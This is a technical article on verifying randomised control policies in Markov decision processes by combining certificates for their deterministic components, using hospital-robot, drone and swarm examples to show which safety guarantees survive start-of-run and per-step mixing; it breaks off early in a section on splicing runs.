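# Verifying stochastic AI policies through their deterministic components

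## What is a stochastic policy, and what does it mean to certify its parts?

A stochastic policy is a rule for choosing actions that leaves some of the choices to chance. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, often produces such policies. Language models often use them too, drawing their output piece by piece from a probability distribution. Verifying a policy means proving that it meets a stated requirement, rather than only testing it. Random choices make the proof more laborious. One way to reduce the work is to build the policy from deterministic controllers, which never randomise, prove each one safe on its own, and choose among them at random. The separate proofs are only sometimes enough to prove the randomised policy safe, and for systems with finitely many states it is possible to say exactly why.

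### A robot in a corridor

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for every state s and action a, known probabilities P(s'|s,a) of moving to each next state s'. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

For example, a hospital delivery robot might have four states (dock, corridor, ward and stairwell) and two actions (slow and fast). From the dock, either action takes it to the corridor. In the corridor, going slow gets it to the ward with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor. Going fast gets it to the ward with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it falls into the stairwell. Staff then carry it back to the corridor. Once the robot reaches the ward, it stays there. The stairwell is the hazard,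 meaning a state the policy must avoid. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, for instance dock, slow, corridor, slow, corridor, slow, and then ward forever.

A policy is any rule that picks an action based on what the robot has observed so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a policy in its most general form, as a rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history of states and actions. Most policies in use are far simpler. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state or observation, and a deterministic policy puts all its probability on a single action. A policy with both properties is a table with one action per state. The robot has 2⁴ = 16 such tables, but they produce only two distinct behaviours, always slow and always fast, because speed makes no difference outside the corridor. Memoryless stochastic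 policies produce a continuum of behaviours, one for each probability of going fast in the corridor.

Once someone fixes a policy, no choice remains open and the system becomes a purely random process, the induced Markov chain. If a memoryless policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the chain moves from s to s' with probability

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

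Each term multiplies the chance of choosing an action by the chance that the action leads to s'. The sum runs over all actions because several may lead to s'. Suppose the robot goes fast in the corridor with probability 0.3. Its chance of falling on each attempt is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03, and the same arithmetic gives the rest of the bottom row.

| Choice in the corridor | To the ward | Stays in the corridor | To the stairwell |
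|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fast with probability 0.3, otherwise slow | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The reachable set of a policy contains every state that the system has a positive probability of entering under that policy. For the always-slow robot, these states are the dock, corridor and ward. If a policy has any chance of going fast in the corridor, whether 0.3 or one in a million, its reachable set also includes the stairwell. Verification software uses reachable sets to save work. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) start from the initial state and add only the states that the policy's possible actions can lead to. They then weight the transitions by the formula above and pass the chain to a model checker, a program that computes how likely the chain is to satisfy a formally stated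 property.

### Controllers with memory

Histories grow without limit, so nobody can write down a general policy as a table. A finite-state controller replaces the history with a fixed set of memory states. The deterministic version has an initial memory state, a rule that gives the next action and a rule that updates the memory. Poupart and Boutilier, in *Bounded Finite State Controllers*, describe it as a directed graph with an action at each node and an observation on each edge. The controller takes the action at its current node, receives an observation and follows the matching edge to the next node. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. Both papers deal with partially observable problems (POMDPs), in which the controller receives signals about the state but may never see the state itself. Main and Randour (2022),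 in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, let the action depend on both the memory state and the system's current state.

We can apply that last convention to the robot. Its memory has two states, 1 and 2, and it goes slow in state 1 and fast in state 2. The memory starts in state 1, switches to state 2 after any attempt in the corridor, and never switches back. The robot therefore tries once at low speed and, if it is still in the corridor, tries again at high speed. This controller is deterministic because the same history always produces the same action, but it is not memoryless because it acts differently on two visits to the same corridor.

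Knowing that the robot is in the corridor is thus no longer enough to predict what comes next. The induced chain has to run over pairs of a system state and a memory state, a construction that *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) gives for controllers that may randomise. In Main and Randour's convention, write α(a|m,s) for the probability of action a in memory state m and system state s, and β(m'|m,s,a) for the probability that the memory then moves to m'. The chain's transitions are

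$$P\big((s',m') \mid (s,m)\big) = \sum_{a} \alpha(a \mid m,s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, \beta(m' \mid m,s,a).$$

For a deterministic controller, every α and β is 0 or 1. The robot's chain can reach five of its eight pairs, including the stairwell with memory state 2. The robot falls only if its slow attempt fails and it then tips over on the fast one, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Main and Randour identify three places where randomness can enter such a machine: the initial memory state, the action and the memory update.

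Choosing the initial memory state at random amounts to choosing a whole controller at random. One machine can contain several deterministic controllers with no transitions between them, so that the initial draw selects one and the run follows it to the end. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The draw determines only where the chain starts, so it does not appear in the transition formula.

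With a random action, also called a per-step draw or behavioural strategy, the controller makes a fresh random choice every time it acts. With a random update, the machine chooses at random what to store, while its action rule stays the same. For example, after a failed slow attempt, a coin toss might determine whether the robot's memory moves to 2 or remains at 1. Main and Randour classify finite-memory policies by which of these choices are random, and the resulting classes differ in the behaviour they can produce.

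*Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, observes that software implements this sampling as a deterministic function that takes external random bits as input. If those bits are fixed in advance, the policy is deterministic. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats language-model policies as deterministic because their random seeds were set beforehand. A proof about such a policy covers its behaviour under the chosen seeds. Other seeds may produce different controllers, which again raises the question of how to combine proofs about several controllers.

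### Two meanings of "bounded"

A certificate is a checkable proof that a policy meets a specified requirement when it starts from specified states. Papers on controllers and certificates use "bounded" in two unrelated ways that are easy to confuse.

Poupart and Boutilier use "bounded" to describe a controller's size. Their algorithm improves a controller while keeping the number of nodes fixed, except that it occasionally adds a node when it gets stuck. A controller bounded in this sense can still run forever.

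In verification the bound is more often on time. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether, from every starting state, the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps stays at or below a threshold. The certificate covers only those k steps. Bounded model checking is limited in the same way because it explores only the states within k steps of the start. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can therefore find violations but cannot prove that there are none. They address this with k-induction, which searches for k-step sequences that end in a violation and may begin in any state, including states that no run visits. Every long violating run would have to end in such a sequence. If none exists, and the early steps contain no violation, then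 runs of any length are free of violations. If one exists but doesn't start in an initial state, the result is inconclusive and the search must continue with a larger k.

Both sorts of bound are available for the two-memory robot. Its controller is about as small as one with memory can be. The robot can first fall at step 3, after one step from the dock and one failed slow attempt. A certificate for two steps would therefore correctly put the probability of a fall at zero, although the probability over the whole run is 2 per cent.

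### What a certificate can require

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety requirement. For mixing controllers, these reduce to roughly three.

The strictest requirement is avoidance, which means the policy enters a hazard with probability zero. In a finite system, this holds exactly when no hazard is reachable. Always-slow satisfies avoidance.

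A probability cap is a weaker requirement that allows the hazard to be reachable, as long as the chance of ever entering it stays below a set limit. Under a 5 per cent cap, the two-memory robot passes because its chance is 2 per cent, while the always-fast robot fails at 10 per cent.

An expected-cost cap assigns a cost to each step and limits the average total cost of a run. If each fall has a cost of 1, the always-fast robot has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.111. This is slightly more than its chance of ever falling, because the robot can fall again after staff carry it back to the corridor.

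The last two requirements are not equivalent, though one implies the other in a special case. The probability of ever entering a hazard is at most the expected number of visits to it, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues cite as a standard way of handling probability caps conservatively. Keeping the expected number of falls under 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of a fall under 5 per cent. But a low chance of falling does not guarantee a low expected number of falls. A robot that falls exactly once every run and a robot that falls a hundred times in one run out of a hundred both average one fall per run, yet the chance of ever falling is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations differ, although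 a suitably chosen cost can enforce a probability cap. If later costs are given less weight, a common practice called discounting, even the inequality can fail, because a fall that comes late enough adds almost nothing to the total.

### Why certify the parts at all

Engineers have reasons besides easier proofs to remove randomness from a policy. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to train a stochastic policy and then deploy a deterministic version, on the ground that stochastic controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems with caps on expected cost, and proves that under certain assumptions training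 converges to the best deterministic policy once the noise is switched off. Grand-Clément adds that it is awkward to explain to a doctor why a treatment was chosen partly at random.

But policies are often random for a reason. Bacci and Parker note that randomness helps a learner explore, copes with partial observation, and can balance competing objectives. In the robot example, a 5 per cent cap on falls rules out always going fast, while always going slow takes 1.25 attempts on average and uses none of the allowance. Going fast some of the time gains speed while keeping falls within the cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that stochastic policies remain central to language modelling and alignment, where they represent uncertainty and allow controlled sampling.

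Stochastic policies tend to take more computation to verify than deterministic ones, because a deterministic controller follows only one action from each state and so tends to produce a smaller Markov chain. In one of Gross and Spieker's benchmarks, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. Keeping only the policy's most probable action produced a chain with 625 states, which took 1.5 seconds to build and check. Keeping every action the policy might take produced 15,625 states and took 1,325 seconds. For neural policies over continuous states, a verifier also has to group similar states together. Bacci and Parker found that learned stochastic policies tend to assign very different action probabilities across states, so their method has to track an interval of probabilities for each group.

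*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature methods examine one decision at a time. They check whether a network could pick an unsafe action for any input in a given region. A policy that passes this check at every step may still fail over a long run as small errors compound, so guarantees about individual decisions may not guarantee that the whole policy is safe.

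Certificates for several deterministic controllers, the components, are not enough to certify a stochastic policy that chooses among them at random, because the policy's safety also depends on when it makes the random choice. Suppose the components are always-slow and always-fast, with certified chances of falling of 0 and 0.1, and the policy chooses always-fast with probability 0.3. If the robot draws once, at the dock, and keeps the result, it falls with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If it draws afresh at every step, a failed slow attempt gives it another chance of going fast. Each attempt then ends in a fall with probability 0.03 and in success with probability 0.83, so the probability of ever falling is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.83), or about 0.035. Under a safety limit of 3 per cent, the first policy passes and the second fails, although the components and the odds are the same.

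The answer therefore depends on when the draw is made, what the certificates guarantee, and what the policy observes. The guarantee matters because avoidance depends only on which states are reachable, whereas the two caps depend on the probability of reaching them. Observation matters because, after a switch, a component may take over in a state where its usual action is harmful but which its sensors cannot distinguish from one where that action is harmless.

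## If one certified controller is drawn at the start of each run, which guarantees carry over?

When a single draw at the start decides which component controls the whole run (a start-of-run draw), avoidance and both kinds of cap carry over from the components to the mix, but several other natural-sounding guarantees do not.

### Why avoidance and caps carry over

Suppose there are n components and the draw picks component i with probability wᵢ, where the weights add up to 1. After the draw, the run unfolds exactly as it would if component i were the only controller. Any event E, such as "the robot falls at some point", therefore has probability

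$$P_{\text{mix}}(E) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_i(E),$$

where Pᵢ(E) is the probability of E under component i alone. The formula also covers events that depend on an entire infinite run. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, build the mix as one machine with a random initial memory state, the same construction as before. The probability of any finite opening of a run, for instance dock, fast, corridor, fast, stairwell, is then the weighted sum of its probabilities under the components. The probabilities of finite openings determine those of all other events, and the formula follows.

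Avoidance guarantees carry over because they depend only on whether the probability of reaching a hazard is zero. An opening of a run has positive probability under the mix exactly when it has positive probability under some component that the draw can pick. The reachable set of the mix is therefore the union of those components' reachable sets, so if no component can reach a hazard, the mix can't either.

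The same reasoning covers every requirement that each run meets or violates on its own. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these trace properties. Their examples include never writing to a network after reading from a file, and eventually answering every request. Mixing creates no new runs, so if every run of every component has the property, every run of the mix has it too.

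Caps carry over because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. If every component keeps the probability of a fall at or below c, then

$$P_{\text{mix}}(\text{fall}) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{fall}) \le \sum_i w_i\, c = c.$$

Expected costs average in the same way, and so do probabilities that must stay above a minimum, such as reaching the ward in at least 99% of runs. If every controller meets a bound, a random draw from them meets it too, whatever the weights. For example, the always-slow robot never falls and the two-memory robot falls in 2% of runs, so any draw between them meets a 5% cap on falls.

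Knowing the weights gives a tighter bound, even when one component has no certificate. That component's failure rate is at most 1, so a weight of ε adds at most ε to the total failure rate. Suppose a robot uses controllers certified to fall in at most 2% of runs for 99.5% of its runs, and an untested controller for the other 0.5%. It then falls in at most 0.995 × 2% + 0.5% = 2.49% of runs.

That allowance works only for probability caps. Avoidance requires zero probability of failure, so a single untested component leaves it unproved, however small its weight. The allowance fails for expected cost because one run can contain any number of falls. An untested controller with a weight of 0.5% that falls 1,000 times per run adds 5 falls to the average. The untested component is guaranteed to add at most εM only if no run can cost more than some amount M.

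### A mix can pass although one part fails

The reverse does not hold, because a mix can meet a failure cap that one of its controllers exceeds. Suppose the draw has a 0.9 probability of picking a controller that never fails and a 0.1 probability of picking one that fails in 5% of runs. The mix fails in 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of runs, which meets a 1% cap even though the second controller's failure rate is five times the cap. A hospital that counts falls per year may find this acceptable. But in one delivery out of ten the risk is 5%, and anyone who can see the result of the draw knows which deliveries those are.

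Avoidance is an exception, because an average of non-negative numbers with positive weights is zero only if all of them are zero. So if a mix can never reach a hazard, none of its components can either.

Engineers sometimes mix controllers because no single one meets every requirement. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, describe a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for an unreliable train. The commuter wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey time below 27. No deterministic strategy achieves both, but a random draw at the start of the run can, by choosing between always taking the train and cycling after two failed attempts to take it.

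### The general condition

A policy and a starting state together produce a probability distribution over runs. Let G be the set of these distributions that satisfy a given guarantee. Drawing one controller at the start of each run produces a weighted average of the controllers' distributions, so the guarantee carries over to every such mixture exactly when G is convex, meaning that G contains every weighted average of its members.

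If G is convex and contains every component's distribution, it also contains the mix. If G is not convex, it has two members with a weighted average that lies outside it. Choosing between the policies that produce these two distributions, with the weights as probabilities, breaks a guarantee that each policy meets. (Two members are enough, because one can build an average of many distributions by averaging two at a time.) Non-convexity may be harmless in a particular system, because the available controllers may never produce two such distributions.

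Avoidance and both caps pass this test. Each limits a quantity whose value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the individual controllers, and such a limit always defines a convex set. Requiring several such limits at once also defines a convex set.

More generally, many guarantees put an upper limit on some score ρ, such as a typical delay or a measure of risk. Such a guarantee survives mixing, wherever one sets the limit, exactly when a mix never scores higher than the highest-scoring of its parts:

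$$\rho(\lambda F + (1-\lambda) G') \le \max\{\rho(F), \rho(G')\} \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where F and G' are the distributions of the cost or delay under two components. Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, study which scores have this property. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) introduces a class of risk measures that have it by design, some of them built from sets of acceptable distributions much like G.

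### Scores that survive and scores that do not

Conditional probabilities survive, although they do not average with the weights of the draw. Suppose a hospital requires that, among the runs in which the robot takes the lift, it blocks the door in at most 5%. One component takes the lift in half of its runs and blocks the door in 1% of those. Another takes it in 1% of its runs and blocks the door in 4% of those. Under an even draw, the robot takes the lift in 25.5% of runs and blocks the door in 0.27%, which gives a conditional rate of about 1.06%. The simple average would be 2.5%, but the component that seldom uses the lift has little influence on the result. To see that the cap always survives, rewrite P(block | lift) ≤ c as

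$$P(\text{block and lift}) - c\,P(\text{lift}) \le 0.$$

Both probabilities average under mixing, so the left-hand side stays at or below zero.

A cap on a quantile is equivalent to a cap on a probability. For example, saying that the 95th percentile of the delivery time is at most 20 steps means that at least 95% of runs finish within 20 steps. If this is true of every component, it is true of the mix. Wang and Wu note that quantiles satisfy the inequality above in both directions. If two components have 95th percentiles of 12 and 18 steps, the 95th percentile of any mix of them lies between 12 and 18.

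Variance, which measures how widely outcomes spread around their mean, does not survive. Let one controller always finish in 10 steps and another always in 30. Each has variance 0. An even draw has a mean of 20, every run misses that mean by 10, and the variance is 100. If component i has mean mᵢ and the mix has mean m, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i \operatorname{Var}_i + \sum_i w_i (m_i - m)^2.$$

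The first sum stays within the cap, and the second is the variance that mixing adds. The second sum is zero if all components have the same mean, and at most d²/4 if their means lie within d of each other. So if the certificates also bound the component means, a variance cap carries over to the mix with a known increase.

Drawing one controller at the start of each run differs from diversification, which reduces variance by averaging outcomes. An investor who puts half of their money into each of two funds receives the average of the two outcomes, so good luck in one can offset bad luck in the other. A start-of-run draw is like tossing a coin to choose one fund and putting all the money into it. Wang and Wu make the same contrast and point out that variance behaves in opposite ways under averaging and random selection.

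A cap on the average cost of the worst 10% of runs fails too. In finance this score is the conditional value-at-risk. Take one controller that costs 1 in every run and another that costs 10 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise. The first scores 1. The worst 10% of the second consists of the 1% of runs that cost 10 and a further 9% that cost nothing, so it also scores (0.01 × 10 + 0.09 × 0) / 0.1 = 1. Under an even draw, 0.5% of runs cost 10 and half of all runs cost 1. The worst 10% then averages

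$$\frac{0.005 \times 10 + 0.095 \times 1}{0.1} = 1.45.$$

Most of the risky controller's worst 10% of runs had zero cost. In the mix, runs that cost 1 replace them. If the draw picks the constant-cost controller only one time in ten, the score rises to 1.81.

If costs cannot be negative, the average cost of the mix's worst 10% of runs is at most twice the cap that each component meets. These runs fall into two groups. Some are among their own component's worst 10%, and their total cost is no more than that component's certificate allows. The rest cost at most the cap each. Summed over the components, each group adds at most one cap to the mix's average.

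Křetínský and Meggendorfer found the same effect with payoffs, where low values are the bad ones. Suppose one policy earns 5 in every run, and another earns 10 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest. The worst 20% of runs average 5 under either policy, but any mix of the two does worse, and choosing between them with equal probability gives 3.75. They conclude that randomising never helps when a tail average is the only requirement, because some deterministic memoryless policy is at least as good. Mixing becomes useful when there is a second requirement. If the overall average must be at least 6 and the worst 5% of runs must average at least 2, neither policy meets both requirements. Choosing the first policy with probability 75% meets both, with an overall average of 6 and an average of 2.5 over the worst 5%.

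Wang and Wu explain why it is hard to find a risk measure without this defect. They consider scores that shift by a fixed amount when a fixed surcharge is added to every run. Among these, only multiples of the expected value are convex both under pooling of outcomes, as the investor does, and under mixing of distributions. A score that rewards diversification will therefore tend to have this defect when the controller is drawn at random. This is a reason to state the requirements for a mixed policy as caps on probability or expected cost where possible, such as a cap on the chance that a run costs more than 5.

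A guarantee that contains an "or" may not carry over, even when each half is a simple cap on a risk. Suppose a controller must keep either its risk of a fall or its risk of a collision below 1%. One component never falls but collides in 10% of runs, and the other never collides but falls in 10% of runs. Each component meets the requirement, but choosing between them with equal probability violates it, because the risk of each accident is then 5%.

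A comparison may also contain an implicit "or". Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, study requirements that compare the probabilities of different events. The requirement "the robot visits ward A exactly as often as ward B" carries over to the mixture, because the difference between the two probabilities is zero for every component and so averages to zero. "The two probabilities differ by at most 0.1" also carries over. But "they differ by at least 0.1" may not, because it means that either A's probability is at least 0.1 higher or B's is. A component that visits A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4 meets this requirement, and so does one with those probabilities swapped, but an even draw between them visits each ward with probability 0.5 and fails it.

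### Guarantees that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Checking each run alone may not be enough to verify it. One example is the requirement that the outcome be certain from the start. If one controller always delivers to ward A and another always delivers to ward B, the robot's destination is known before it moves when either controller is used alone. When a coin toss picks the controller, the destination depends on the toss. The mix also violates observational determinism, a security requirement under which any two runs that look the same at the start to a user without clearance must continue to look the same to that user. Each controller alone meets this requirement, but two runs of the mix can start identically and end in different wards.

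For guarantees that depend only on which runs are possible, convexity amounts to a simpler test. The runs a mix can produce are exactly those that at least one of its parts can produce, so the guarantee survives if the union of two acceptable sets of runs is always acceptable. Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties*, apply this test to a formal language for describing runs over time. They interpret its formulas in two ways. Under the first, each run may reach a goal in its own time, so the requirement can be checked one run at a time and survives unions. Under the second, all runs must reach the goal at the same step, and the requirement does not survive unions. In their counterexample, one set contains a single run that reaches the goal at step 0, and another contains a single run that reaches it at step 1. Each set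 meets the requirement, but their union fails it because the two runs reach the goal at different steps.

Some hyperproperties do survive mixing, such as the requirement that all runs finish within some common time limit. If two controllers have limits of 50 and 80 steps, their mix has a limit of 80. The wording of a requirement often shows whether it will survive. If every run must have a matching run in the set, the match is still there after mixing. Noninterference is largely of this kind, since it requires that for every run with secret commands, there is a run without them that looks the same to ordinary users. If a requirement constrains every pair of runs, mixing can break it, because the two runs may come from different components.

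Clarkson and Schneider also classify a cap on mean response time over all runs as a hyperproperty, because quick responses in some runs can make up for slow ones in others. Once the runs have probabilities, a cap that every controller meets also holds when one of them is drawn at random. The mean response time is the expected total waiting time divided by the expected number of requests, so the rearrangement used for conditional probabilities also applies here.

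A mix can also satisfy a secrecy guarantee that one of its components violates. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. But a version of the system that always outputs the secret bit reveals it completely. If the three behaviours are treated as components and one is drawn with equal odds, the set of possible outputs still reveals nothing, but the mix leaks information statistically because the output equals the secret in two runs out of three.

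### Guarantees about each moment in time

Other requirements constrain the probability of being in each state at each step. *MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) treats a Markov decision process under a fixed policy as a rule that turns one distribution over states into the next. The policy produces a sequence of distributions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, …, where μₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, and every distribution must lie in a safe set H. In a chemical reaction network, for example, the concentration of some compound might have to stay at or below 10%.

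Each of these safe sets H consists of the state distributions that satisfy certain linear inequalities, so it is convex. At every step, the mix's distribution is the weighted average of the components' distributions, so if every component stays in H at every step, the mix does too.

Reusing the components' proofs is worthwhile here because new ones can be very hard to find. Even with no choices left open, deciding whether the sequence stays in H is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, a long-standing question about whether certain number sequences ever turn negative. Akshay and colleagues therefore search for a restricted form of certificate, a set of distributions defined by linear inequalities that contains the starting distribution, lies inside H and is closed under the next step. If each component has such a set, no new search is needed. Each component's distribution stays in its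 own set, and therefore in H, and because H is convex, their average stays in H too.

The converse fails, because a stochastic policy can meet a requirement that no deterministic controller meets. One example in the 2023 paper has three states, and the probability of being in state B must be exactly 1/4 at every step. The system starts in A with probability 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4. From A it can stay or move to B, and from B it always moves on. A deterministic controller moves either all of the probability in A to B or none of it, so after the first step the probability of being in B is 3/4 or 0. The only policy that works moves from A to B with probability 1/3 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third, and keeps raising the probability towards 1.

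Guarantees of reaching a target at some step carry over less reliably. *Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) considers a swarm of robots on a grid. At some step at least 90% of the swarm must be at the goal, and until then no more than 10% may be in the restricted cells at any one time. Suppose one controller has every robot at the goal on even steps and away from it on odd steps, while another does the opposite. Either controller reaches the 90% mark if the whole swarm uses it. But if each robot draws its own controller with even odds, about half of the swarm is at the goal at every step, so the swarm never reaches 90%.

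A certificate for reaching a target contains a set of distributions and a function that starts at some non-negative value, falls by at least 1 per step and cannot go below zero before the target is reached. The function therefore limits how many steps a component can take to get there. Two components with valid certificates can still arrive at different steps, and the mix may then miss the target because nothing ensures that the first component is still there when the second arrives. The first component's safety proof may also end when that component arrives, although the mix still has to keep out of the restricted cells. Both problems disappear if every component stays at the target once it gets there and the target distributions are themselves safe.

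*Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić, 2025) extends such certificates to requirements like "infinitely often, the probability of being in state B is at least 0.249". These requirements can also fail for a mix of controllers that each meet them. Each of the two alternating controllers puts all the probability on the goal infinitely often, but the mix never has more than half of it there.

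For a swarm, the guarantees also depend on whether the robots share one draw or each draw separately. If they share one, the whole swarm follows a single controller and meets whatever requirement that controller meets. The averages apply when each robot draws separately. However, some policies in the 2024 paper choose actions based on where the rest of the swarm is. If half of the robots follow another controller, the swarm differs from the one assumed in such a policy's certificate, and the proof no longer applies.

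### When the draw depends on the start

The averaging formula assumes that every certificate refers to the same starting states and that the controller is drawn independently of the state in which the run starts.

The corridor robot shows why the first condition is necessary. If the robot starts in the ward, always-fast satisfies avoidance because the robot stays there. From the dock, always-slow satisfies avoidance but always-fast does not. Both controllers can therefore have valid avoidance certificates, always-slow from the dock and always-fast from the ward, but drawing between them at the dock may still send the robot down the stairs.

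Dependence between the choice of controller and the starting conditions is easier to overlook. Suppose 5% of a delivery drone's flights start in a storm. Controller A crashes on all of these flights and on no others, so its crash rate would be 5% if it flew every flight. Controller B never crashes. A dispatcher selects A in storms and B at all other times. Controller A flies 5% of the time, so the averaging formula predicts a crash rate of 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%. The true rate is 5%, twenty times as high, because A flies in every storm and crashes each time.

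The mix still meets a 5% cap, but that is luck. Suppose B also has a weakness and crashes on the 5% of flights that start in extreme heat. Both controllers now have a crash rate of 5%. The dispatcher still selects A in storms and B otherwise, and the drone crashes on 10% of flights. To see what went wrong, write μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s, wᵢ(s) for the probability of selecting controller i there, and fᵢ(s) for its probability of failing from there. The failure rate is

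$$\sum_s \mu(s) \sum_i w_i(s)\, f_i(s).$$

If wᵢ(s) is the same for every s, the overall failure rate is the weighted average of the controllers' failure rates. Otherwise, the controllers' average failure rates guarantee only that the overall rate is no more than their sum. With ten controllers, each capped at 1%, the overall failure rate could reach 10%.

A stronger certificate removes the problem. If every controller's failure probability fᵢ(s) is at most c from every starting state s, then the total is also at most c, whatever rule the dispatcher uses. Bacci and Parker compute certificates of this kind. Controller A could not obtain such a certificate for any c below 100%. Avoidance certificates need no strengthening, provided they all cover the same starts, because a failure probability that averages zero is zero from every start that can occur.

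In the 2024 paper, Akshay and colleagues distinguish certificates that cover one given starting distribution, at least one distribution in a set, and all distributions in a set. Two certificates that each cover at least one distribution may not cover the same one, so they may not guarantee anything about a mix. Certificates for all distributions in a set are the right kind for a dispatcher, as long as the set includes the starting distributions that the dispatcher's rule creates, such as the storm-only starts that controller A faces.

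A draw whose odds depend on the starting state can also break equal treatment. Gerlach and colleagues study, among other questions, whether a policy reaches a target with the same probability from two different starting states. Suppose one controller delivers 90% of orders on time from either of two pharmacies, and another delivers 60% from either. Each controller treats the pharmacies equally, and so does a draw with the same odds at both. But if the draw is more likely to pick the better controller at one pharmacy, orders from that pharmacy are more likely to arrive on time.

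### Certificates that come from tests

Some certificates rest on test runs and hold only with a stated confidence. A typical one says that, with 99% confidence, the failure rate is at most 1%. The guarantee for the mix needs all of these statements to be true together. If the certificate for component i has a probability δᵢ of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n.$$

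By the union bound, ten certificates at 99% confidence each give at least 90% confidence in the cap for the mix. The bound holds even if the tests share equipment or data and so tend to go wrong together. To have 99% confidence for the mix, each of the ten certificates needs 99.9%.

The extra confidence takes fairly few additional runs. If a controller fails more than 1% of the time, the chance that it passes N independent test runs is less than 0.99ᴺ. Getting this below 1% takes 459 runs, and getting it below 0.1% takes 688. Ten components therefore need 6,880 failure-free runs. Testing the mix directly would take only 459, but the result would apply only to the weights used in the test, whereas the ten separate certificates cover every choice of weights. A component that the draw picks once in a thousand runs may not be worth testing 688 times, since leaving it untested adds at most 0.1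 percentage points to the bound.

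## What changes when the choice is made afresh at every step?

A policy that draws a component at every step can switch components in the middle of a run. It can then reach an unsafe state even if each component avoids unsafe states when run alone. This failure cannot occur when the policy draws one component at the start and keeps it for the whole run.

### A two-step example

A deterministic system starts in state 0 and has two actions, a and b. From state 0, a leads to state 1 and b leads to state 2. From state 1, a leads to the goal and b leads to the hazard. From state 2, b leads to the goal and a leads to the hazard.

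The controller "always a" reaches the goal through state 1, and "always b" reaches it through state 2. Neither can reach the hazard, so a policy that randomly picks one of them at the start of a run and follows it throughout can't either.

Suppose instead that the policy draws afresh at each step, picking always-a with probability p and always-b with probability 1−p. It reaches the goal if its two draws agree and the hazard if they differ. They can differ in two ways, a then b or b then a, so

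$$P(\text{hazard}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

For a fair coin this is 1/2. Two controllers that never fail have produced a policy that fails half the time.

Lopsided odds help less than one might expect. With p = 0.01 the policy fails in 1.98% of rounds. If the system returns to state 0 after each success and starts another round, the probability of hitting the hazard within 100 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.0198)¹⁰⁰, or about 86%. In a start-of-run draw, a 1% weight adds at most 1 percentage point to the failure rate of the whole run, but in a per-step draw the 1% applies at every step. If the main controller is safe and the other has weight ε, a run of T steps is certainly safe only when the draw never picks the other one, which gives

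$$P(\text{hazard within } T \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

For ε = 0.01 and 100 rounds (200 steps), the bound is 86.6%. The example almost reaches the bound, even though its second controller also has a certificate.

The failures come from drawing again in states 1 and 2, not from the number of draws. A policy that draws only in state 0 and keeps the result until the round ends makes 100 draws in 100 rounds and never fails.

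### Splicing one run onto another

The failing run through state 1 is 0, a, 1, b, hazard. It starts as an always-a run, then continues as always-b would from state 1. But always-b is certified only from state 0, and its runs from there never visit state 1, so nobody had a reason to check what it does there.

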